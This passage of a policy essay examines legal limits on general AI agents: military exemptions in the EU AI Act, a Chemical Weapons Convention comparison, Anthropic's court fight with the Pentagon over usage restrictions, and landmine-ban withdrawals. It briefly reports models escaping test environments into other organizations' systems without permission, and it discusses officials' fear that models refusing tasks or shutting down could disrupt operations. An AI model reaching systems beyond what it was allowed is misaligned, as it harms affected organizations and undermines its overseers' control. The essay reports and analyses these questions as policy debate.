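One reason for these exemptions is *competence*, the legal power to make rules on a subject. The EU has only the powers its members give it, and its founding treaty leaves national security to each member alone. The Council of Europe's statute keeps it out of defense. These limits bind the two organizations but not their members, so governments could still write a new treaty that restricts AI agents and covers their own armed forces.

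Secrecy and sovereignty would still be obstacles. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand technical documents and logs from the maker of a high-risk system. If those records leaked from an air-defense program, they would show an enemy which aircraft the software fails to recognize. The Act protects police secrets more narrowly, by keeping the police under its rules but letting them withhold sensitive operational data when they report a fault. Sovereignty is harder to accommodate, because a government responsible for its country's survival does not want a foreign judge to decide which weapons it may use.

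Critics objected to the exemptions while the texts were still under negotiation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and the final exemption added defense and national security. ECNL (2022), a European group that works on law for nonprofits, asked whether "military purposes" would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. Recital 24 partly clarifies this by listing humanitarian work as a civilian purpose, but it does not mention peacekeeping.

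*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, argues that this addition contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law applies when a government orders telephone companies to keep customers' data, even for national security. The AI Act exempts private companies that do such work. The essay also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which stays under the Act. The Act applies when police use AI to track a suspected bomber, but probably not when an intelligence service uses the same program to track the same person.

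In Recital 24, the governments reply that national security is the member states' responsibility and that public international law is the better framework for military AI. This argument would be more convincing if international law had a rule for general-purpose AI agents. The law of war limits whom an army may attack, but no treaty limits how long an agent may run, and the UN talks cover only weapons.

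CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of nongovernmental groups, appealed to the European Convention on Human Rights during the treaty talks. That convention has no general exemption for national security. It lets governments restrict some rights for that purpose, but they must justify each restriction if challenged in court. After the AI treaty opened for signature, Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called its national security clause a "blanket exemption".

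Under the Council of Europe's commentary, exempt activities must still comply with human rights treaties. This is a good safeguard for the Council's 46 members, because people can sue them in the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker for the United States, Israel and Japan, which took part in the negotiations but are outside that court's jurisdiction. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exclusions as necessary to satisfy many nations, and a restriction on AI agents would need some of the same nations to sign.

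### One model for a ministry and for civilians

Suppose a group of countries adopts a restriction on agents that copies the wording of the EU's AI Act. The rule forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use a general agent, except exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Like the AI Act, it doesn't cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory then trains one large model. Civilian customers will get a version that stops after each task, and the defense ministry will get one that can work for weeks inside foreign networks.

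| Stage | Civilian version | Ministry's version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| Testing in a closed environment | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| Testing on real networks | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
| Sale and use | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
| Theft | Rule applies to a thief who runs it | Rule applies to a thief who runs it |

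The rule applies only once the agent leaves the laboratory, so the laboratory can build a complete general agent without breaking it. But tests can go wrong before then. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. The copied wording would probably not cover such accidents, because nobody had planned a test in real-world conditions.

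The exemption covers only products that are exclusively military, so a laboratory that sold one product to everyone would have to comply with the rule. With little extra work, however, it can build two products on the same model, with different memory, tools and time limits, and sell one of them only to a defence ministry. The ministry's product is then exclusively military and exempt.

Countries could close part of this gap by regulating models as well as products, as the AI Act does. A laboratory that supplies the same model to civilians and the military would then have to report the model and keep it secure. A defence ministry that trained its own model, or hired a laboratory with no civilian customers, would still avoid these duties. If the ministry lent its agent to the police, the rules would apply to the agent again, but the regulator could enforce them only if someone reported the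 loan.

The exemption does the most harm to everyone else when a model is stolen. If the laboratory keeps the model at one site, the ministry copies it to 19 more, and thieves have a 1% chance of succeeding at each site every year, the chance of at least one theft a year rises from 1% to about 18%. A thief who runs the agent breaks the rule, but the police would have to find the thief to enforce it. The rule did not require the ministry to guard its copies, count them or warn anyone that one was missing.

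### How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers armies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies to its members' armies and intelligence services. Its 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and in an amount that fits that purpose. An army can therefore make a little nerve agent to test its gas masks. But a country's total stock of the most dangerous chemicals may not exceed one tonne, and the country must declare the laboratory that makes them and admit inspectors. Unlike the EU AI Act, which exempts military uses, the convention applies to armies and limits what they may do.

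The convention also protects military secrets without an exemption. A country under inspection can cover sensitive equipment and switch off its computers, as long as it shows its compliance another way. The American law that carries out the convention goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which restores part of the exemption the treaty left out.

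Several conditions made the convention possible. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, since soldiers can wear masks and the wind can blow gas back over the side that released it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks. Gas had carried a stigma since the First World War, and Iraq's attacks in the 1980s renewed it. Inspectors could also weigh the weapons, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

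Members have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria used a nerve agent after joining in 2013, and British investigators found that Russian agents used one in England in 2018. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons shows how much inspection adds. It also has no military exemption, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it.

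A restriction on AI agents could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of permitted purposes. Armies might, for example, be allowed to run general-purpose agents only in a few declared facilities with no outside connection, to practice defending against them. But military cyber commanders value these agents far more than armies valued chemical weapons in 1990. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve agent, while a model can be copied in minutes. Unless governments find a way to check where the copies run, a restriction without an exemption would work more like the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system.

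## Whether AI developers can refuse military uses

Even if governments exempt their armed forces from a restriction on AI agents, the companies that build the agents could refuse to supply the military. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and customers must accept each company's *usage policy*, its rules on what they may do with a model. A company could forbid a defense ministry to run its model unsupervised for weeks, even though no law does. The company would have to keep that rule when a government objected, and it would need some way to enforce it.

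### Pledges and reversals

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. That June the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. He added that Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019, but the program continued. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now makes the Army's Maven Smart System.

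OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The rewritten policy still banned using OpenAI's models to develop or use weapons, but it allowed other defense work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense and security agencies and their contractors, though its policy still banned military use by everyone else. In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Two senior Google executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

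By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described a close relationship between the military and all four companies, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

Google and Meta said they changed course because companies in rival states would not hold back even if companies in democracies did, which is much the same reason states give for arming. The pledges were also easy to drop because nobody outside the companies had a right to enforce them.

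### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work, and American intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In 2025 the company began supplying Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by federal judge Rita Lin, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

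Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an *"any lawful use" clause*, which lets a military use a purchased AI model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's own policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy made the clause mandatory in every department contract for AI services.

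Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

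Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued under one in San Francisco and under the other in Washington.

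### Who sets the terms

The government first argues that a company should have no say in a lawful operation, because voters elect the president, Congress makes the law, and officers answer for breaking it. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Parnell also said that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic refused, so officials presented the dispute as one over who decides. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in April that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

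The government also worried that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behavior, before or during a battle if it felt that someone was crossing its "red lines". Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a March filing in which government lawyers made this argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. In missile defense, even a 30-second delay can mean missing the chance to intercept, so no commander could rely on such a call.

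Anthropic's case rests on what its models can do. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the restrictions reflected the company's knowledge of how its product fails, not a judgment on how the department runs its operations. On surveillance, he worried about abuse that the law had not foreseen. Agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, and AI could combine them into a file on almost every American, which agencies previously lacked the staff to do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

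The argument from the government's authority is strong against a company that wants to approve operations one by one, but weaker against one that declines to sell a product for a particular job, because the government can buy elsewhere. Limiting military use to "lawful" purposes is also a loose restriction, because no American law forbids weapons that choose their own targets, and Directive 3000.09, which governs them, is department policy that Hegseth can have rewritten.

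Anthropic's position has weaknesses too. Its reliability argument no longer applies once models are reliable enough, and the department has its own testers to judge when that is. A usage policy also leaves hard cases unresolved. If an officer launches a swarm and Claude assigns targets to the drones, someone has to decide whether that is autonomous warfare, and Anthropic's lawyers are not elected to make that decision. Joel Thayer, who backed the government in court, gave the most reasonable version of this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

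### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defense procurement provision, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
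| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was a risk | No more than any other "black box" AI model | Yes, since Claude might not perform as needed |
| Procedure | The department skipped required steps | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
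| Result | The label and the wider bans are void | The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

Part of the difference lies in the wording of the two laws. One applies to an adversary, a term that hardly fits an American company with a top-secret clearance, while the 2018 law applies to a person, which includes such a company. The 2018 law covers people who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Anthropic argued that this wording implies bad intent. The majority disagreed, reasoning that manipulating a product can simply mean controlling it skillfully, and denying its use can mean declining to allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's view that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

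Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable.

The courts also weighed the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down Claude once it runs on the department's systems. The government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door, leaving a complaint about trust. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here", and that agencies were discussing work with Anthropic's new Mythos model soon afterward. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company.

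The majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the judges' point applies even without a back door, because a model trained to refuse a task will do so without anyone intervening. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

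The two rulings are hardest to reconcile on free speech, where the judges considered the same events but disagreed about the government's motive. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

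Whichever side wins, the litigation has shown that any developer that wants to limit its military customers faces a dilemma. If a restriction is only in the contract, the company must trust the customer to comply, because it cannot see what happens on a classified network. A restriction trained into the model works without the customer's cooperation, but the government can call it a threat for that reason.

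A company that hosts the model on its own computers has more control. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

### What replaced Claude

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon to provide AI in classified settings on the day Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. In *Our agreement with The Department of War*, the company wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, but it protected them differently. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, but bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or department policy requires human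 control. OpenAI said later policy changes would not loosen this restriction. The company also kept the model on cloud servers, where OpenAI's safety software runs, so that nobody could install it on a drone.

Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was a commercial rival of OpenAI, but the contract limit is indeed weaker than it sounds. Department policy already lets some weapons choose their own targets, so a contract that follows it permits those weapons too. Keeping the model in the cloud rules out putting it aboard a small drone, but it does less to stop software on a distant server from directing a swarm, the kind of orchestration the Pentagon has been testing.

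In May 2026 the department announced that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Microsoft, Amazon and others had agreed to put their technology on its classified networks for lawful operational use. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move off Anthropic was nearly complete and that officials were already deploying versions of leading models tuned for military work. The change took about seven months from Trump's order.

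The department had never depended on Claude for everyday work. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department soon announced that it would add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By May, according to the department, more than 1.3 million of the roughly three million people the platform is meant to serve had used it. They had also set up hundreds of thousands of agents. Most of these probably do office chores and count as AI services, but judging by their number, military staff seem to adopt agents quickly when a supplier makes them easy to build.

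### One refusal and many

When Google left Project Maven, another company took over the work, and when Anthropic held to its two restrictions, several companies replaced it. A single refusal causes some disruption, since the Pentagon had to move classified work between models during a war, and it can start a public argument. But it does not keep the military from getting the capability while other companies make models of similar quality.

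Refusing also became far more expensive. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told Judge Lin that the full set of bans could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026, at least 20 times as much. The rulings have since removed the worst of this. Lin struck down the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. By then, the government's lawyers had accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a tool for writing software for military systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Other companies still saw what happened. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

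A joint refusal, unlike a single company's, would leave the military with no supplier of equal quality. Suppose a company values a contract at $100 million a year and would give up $300 million a year to keep AI like its own out of some use. Its refusal achieves this only if every other supplier also refuses. Refusing is the better choice if the company thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all the others will refuse.

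Suppose the government can also blacklist a company that refuses, which would cost the company $2 billion a year, but does so only when another company will supply the AI. The company must then be about 91% sure that all the others will refuse before it does. The threat works because the companies compete. If they all refused, blacklisting them would leave the military without their models, and the government would lose its easiest way to pressure them. Hegseth could comfortably threaten Anthropic because, as he told its leaders, he had other vendors.

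Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers signed agreements. A formal pact among developers to refuse would carry legal risks, since American competition law can punish rivals who agree not to serve a customer. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make companies accept and prioritize defense orders. No court has decided whether the government can use the Act to force a developer to drop its usage policy.

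Even a pact that every American company honored would restrain only the United States. Chinese companies could hardly refuse their own army in public, and nothing suggests that they would try. The United States would then be holding back while its rival deploys, which is the worst outcome for it in the game described earlier. This is the best argument against letting companies set the limit, and it holds even for people who dislike the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The same restriction agreed between the two governments would apply to both countries.

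*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, weaken both kinds of refusal. Their developers can ban military use, but they cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Papers published in 2024 showed that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model, despite Meta's ban on military use. The Chinese units that asked for systems based on DeepSeek did not need a foreign company's consent.

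If every leading developer refused, an army could still use the best open model, so the refusal would set it back by the gap between that model and the leading developers' models. If that gap is close to the seven months that Finke uses for the American lead over China, a boycott that no developer broke would delay the army by about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. That delay may be useful in a crisis or while governments negotiate, but it is not a lasting limit.

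### Which refusals concerned general agents

Neither of the uses that Anthropic refused depends on a general agent, and one that it allowed comes closer than either.

| Use | Anthropic's policy for military customers | Kind of AI it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Refused | Narrow weapon autonomy, or a general agent if one system ran a whole campaign |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused | AI services that sort and combine records |
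| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | AI services |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | AI services, or a general agent for long missions inside a network |

Lethal autonomous warfare partly overlaps with the subject. The appeals court noted that Claude could be set up to identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch a strike by itself. That would be a general-purpose model doing a narrow job. A system that planned and fought for a month without human involvement would be a general agent, and Anthropic's rule would seem to forbid it if it killed people.

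The agent in the enemy's air-defense network kills nobody directly, and a policy that permits offensive cyber operations would seem to permit it. The same is true of ECHOTRIBBLE, although there is no public evidence that the Army meant to build it on Claude. Surveillance would be just as dangerous if a thousand separate services sorted the data and each stopped after every batch.

The other reversals follow the same pattern. Google's old list concerned weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI's dropped ban concerned military customers in general. None of these companies publicly refused to let an armed force run a model for a long time without supervision, so the Anthropic dispute is only indirect evidence of how a government would react to such a refusal. A limit on running time might provoke less anger than a ban on a kind of war, because it might look less like a political judgment. It might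 just as easily provoke more, because it would apply to missions that commanders actually plan.

A company could easily limit the running time of a model it hosts by ending the session. It would have little control over the systems where the limit matters most. Army Cyber Command already works without the most advanced commercial models, so even a joint refusal by their makers might not slow it much. An attack agent has to run on the enemy's machines, where its maker cannot monitor it or end the session.

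Developers could do more if governments had already agreed on a rule. If the United States and China required every agent to stop after 24 hours without signed permission, companies could train their models to comply, test them, and refuse to sell versions that didn't. The Pentagon would have little basis for calling such a refusal a supply-chain risk, because the U.S. government would have required the restriction.

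## What the landmine and cluster-munition bans achieved without the major powers

Governments have twice banned a weapon without waiting for the major powers to agree. The 1997 Ottawa Convention prohibits antipersonnel landmines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits weapons that scatter small bombs, which often fail to go off and then lie in fields like mines. Both treaties are old enough to show how such a ban affects its members and the states that refuse it.

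### Two ways around a veto

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, set a fourteen-month deadline for a landmine ban, before governments had negotiated a text. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) draws on an account in which Canada's parliamentary library credits the ban's success partly to a coalition of small and middle powers that already agreed with one another. The treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

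Norway followed Canada's example after Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006. When a CCW conference that November failed to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway announced its own talks, and the participants adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Article 21 lets members fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions, which made it easier for American allies such as Britain and Germany to join.

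The consensus rule later helped the campaigners, because states that had gone outside the CCW to negotiate a stronger treaty could still block a weaker one there. In 2011 the CCW considered a protocol, backed by the United States, that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states objected that it would give newer ones legal cover, and the proposal failed.

### The powers that stayed out

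The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. In the landmine talks, the Clinton administration sought an exception for Korea, where mines help to defend the South. Russia and China have described mines as a cheap way to guard long borders, and Israel has cited threats from its neighbors. India and Pakistan told the UN in 2024 that they support the landmine treaty's humanitarian aims but have their own security needs, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report by the coalition of campaign groups behind both bans. Egypt and Iran also complained that the negotiations had taken place outside the UN, a method that produced a strong text but gave some states a reason to reject it. American officials have argued that cluster munitions are legitimate weapons and save soldiers' lives.

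Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel accepted a weaker CCW protocol that regulates how armies use mines. Since 2022 Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, which supports the campaigners' claim that weakening a treaty to win over a reluctant power may gain little.

### Effects on members

The treaties' members have given up a great many weapons. The cluster-munition figures below come from Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of that ban's annual report. The 2025 landmine casualty data come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

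| Measure | Landmine ban | Cluster-munition ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | Over 55 million mines, in 94 countries | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million small bombs, in 42 countries |
| Countries that make the weapon or keep the option | 12 as of 2025, none of them members | 18, none of them members |
| Reported use by members' forces | Ukraine; Thailand also accuses Cambodia, which denies it | None since 2008 |
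| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other leftover explosives | 1,063 |

Some of this would have happened without a treaty. The countries most willing to join often had the least use for the weapons, and some of their stocks were old. Comparing members with non-members therefore exaggerates the bans' effect.

The best evidence that the bans had an effect comes from members that gave up something they valued. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined the landmine ban only in 2012, after years of reluctance, and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland destroyed about as many. The bans also helped get mined land cleared, though aid money and the end of wars contributed too. In early 2026, three decades after its war, Croatia became one of 32 members to have finished clearing their known minefields. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity,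 reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that 115,000 antipersonnel mines were destroyed in 2025.

Members also break the rules. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and neither had finished by late 2025. The treaty has no inspectorate that could force them to finish.

### Effects on outsiders

Supporters of the bans believe the treaties also restrain states that never joined. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC still lists 12 as makers or potential makers, and the United States and Israel are not among them, although neither has joined the mine ban. At least 70 armed groups have promised since 1997 to stop using mines.

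Scholars have tried to explain this restraint. Richard Price, a political scientist, argued in 1998 that campaigners succeeded by linking mines to the older rule against weapons that harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, which forced governments that wanted to keep mines to justify them. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argued that a treaty can change what states outside it treat as acceptable, even when the strongest states reject it. American policy in 2022 fits his account. The United States had no legal duty to follow the Ottawa Convention, but it promised not to help anyone break it outside the Korean context.

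The treaty's influence is hard to separate from other causes, because nobody can observe the same states without it. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public disgust with the weapon may have produced both the export ban and the treaty. American forces have laid almost no mines since the 1991 Gulf War, but they have also had little use for them. In most of their wars since then they were attacking or hunting insurgents, and minefields mainly help an army that is holding ground.

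Votes at the UN are even weaker evidence. Every year the General Assembly passes a resolution supporting the landmine ban, and votes in favor rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024, more than the number of countries in the treaty. But Myanmar has voted for the resolution since 2022, and its army has laid more mines since then.

Casualty figures do not settle the question either. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the landmine ban, accounted for half of the 2025 landmine toll, and many of the victims in Syria were returning home to areas that armies had mined earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that year's toll to new use, production and acquisition. All 946 people recorded as killed or injured in cluster-munition attacks in 2025, not counting those harmed by leftover munitions, were in Myanmar and Ukraine, which have not joined that ban. So the bans have not protected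 people from the outsiders most determined to use these weapons.

### American policy since 1992

American policy shows how an outsider can move toward a norm and away from it again without ever joining the treaty.

| Year | President | Change in policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stops exports |
| 1994 | Clinton | Calls for the eventual elimination of mines |
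| 1998 | Clinton | Aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops that aim, but plans to give up mines that do not switch themselves off |
| 2014 | Obama | Limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Lifts the geographic limit |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores it |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Hegseth orders a new policy without the geographic limit |

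Each president could reverse the last one's landmine policy because no treaty prevented it. Biden also reversed his own 2022 policy, which ruled out transfers of antipersonnel mines, when his administration announced two shipments of them to Ukraine in November and December 2024. Ukraine, as a member of the landmine ban, had promised never to acquire any.

Policy on cluster munitions went through a similar cycle. In 2008 the Pentagon said that from 2019 it would stop using those that left more than 1% of their bombs unexploded, but it abandoned the deadline in 2017. Officials kept the weapons available for years without using them much. When Ukraine ran short of ordinary artillery shells in 2023, the United States had large stocks of cluster shells to offer, and it made at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over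 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*.

The Trump administration has gone further. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, even though it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster ban, joined only by Russia. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, with a Bulgarian company taking part. Bulgaria is a member of the ban and has promised not to help anyone acquire such weapons, so the sale would test whether members enforce that promise against an ally.

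### The withdrawals

Until 2025 no state had left either treaty. Then, within a year, members began to leave both.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | March 6, 2025 | It should not rule out weapons that Russia uses |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | The threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed freedom to choose weapons |
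| Finland | Landmines | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | To prepare more flexibly for a changing security situation |
| Poland | Landmines | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | The same as the Baltic states |
| Ukraine | Landmines | July 18, 2025, for a "suspension" | Still a member | Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed its circumstances |

Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the coalition against cluster munitions, linked Lithuania's exit to those that followed and warned of a "domino effect" in a statement from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). The timing fits, but these states were all reacting to the same war, so some might have left without Lithuania's example.

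The armies of several states that chose to leave the landmine treaty had recently said they did not need mines. In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines do little against armored units, that other weapons achieve the same effect or more, and that minefields need watching around the clock. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. Finland also joined a Nordic statement reaffirming commitment to the treaty in October 2024, six months before its prime minister announced plans to leave.

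The governments wanted to be free to use landmines if war came. They had to decide early because, under the treaty, a state that is fighting when its six months' notice runs out stays a member until the war ends. Suppose leaving does a government 3 units of harm, through criticism and spending on new mines, and lacking mines in an invasion would do it 50. It should leave in peacetime if it puts the chance of invasion above 6%. A government that could leave after the invasion began would have much less reason to leave beforehand. The rule protects civilians in wartime by holding members to their promise, but it also encourages members that fear invasion to leave in peacetime.

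Ukraine waited too long to leave the landmine ban, so it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. It relied on a rule that lets states suspend treaties when circumstances change fundamentally. It argued that it had joined because of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. ICBL-CMC replies that the ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and was written with war in mind. The convention that contains the changed-circumstances rule also leaves open what happens to treaties when states go to war, so Ukraine cannot simply rely on it. The critics have the better legal argument, but it has had little practical effect, and Ukrainian soldiers' own videos show them using antipersonnel mines.

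The departures matter militarily only if the states replace the mines they destroyed. Finland, Lithuania and Poland said they would make antipersonnel mines again, and Poland has considered a million of them for its borders with Russia and Belarus. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Europe was planning for such mines again. Campaigners still dispute their value, and Handicap International's *Landminen im Faktencheck* (2026) rejects the argument that mines are indispensable for border defense because they are cheap to make.

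### Living next to a holdout

All five states that left the landmine ban border Russia or Belarus. Belarus belongs to the ban, but it let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory. These withdrawals do not prove that no state can keep such a promise next to a country that has not joined.

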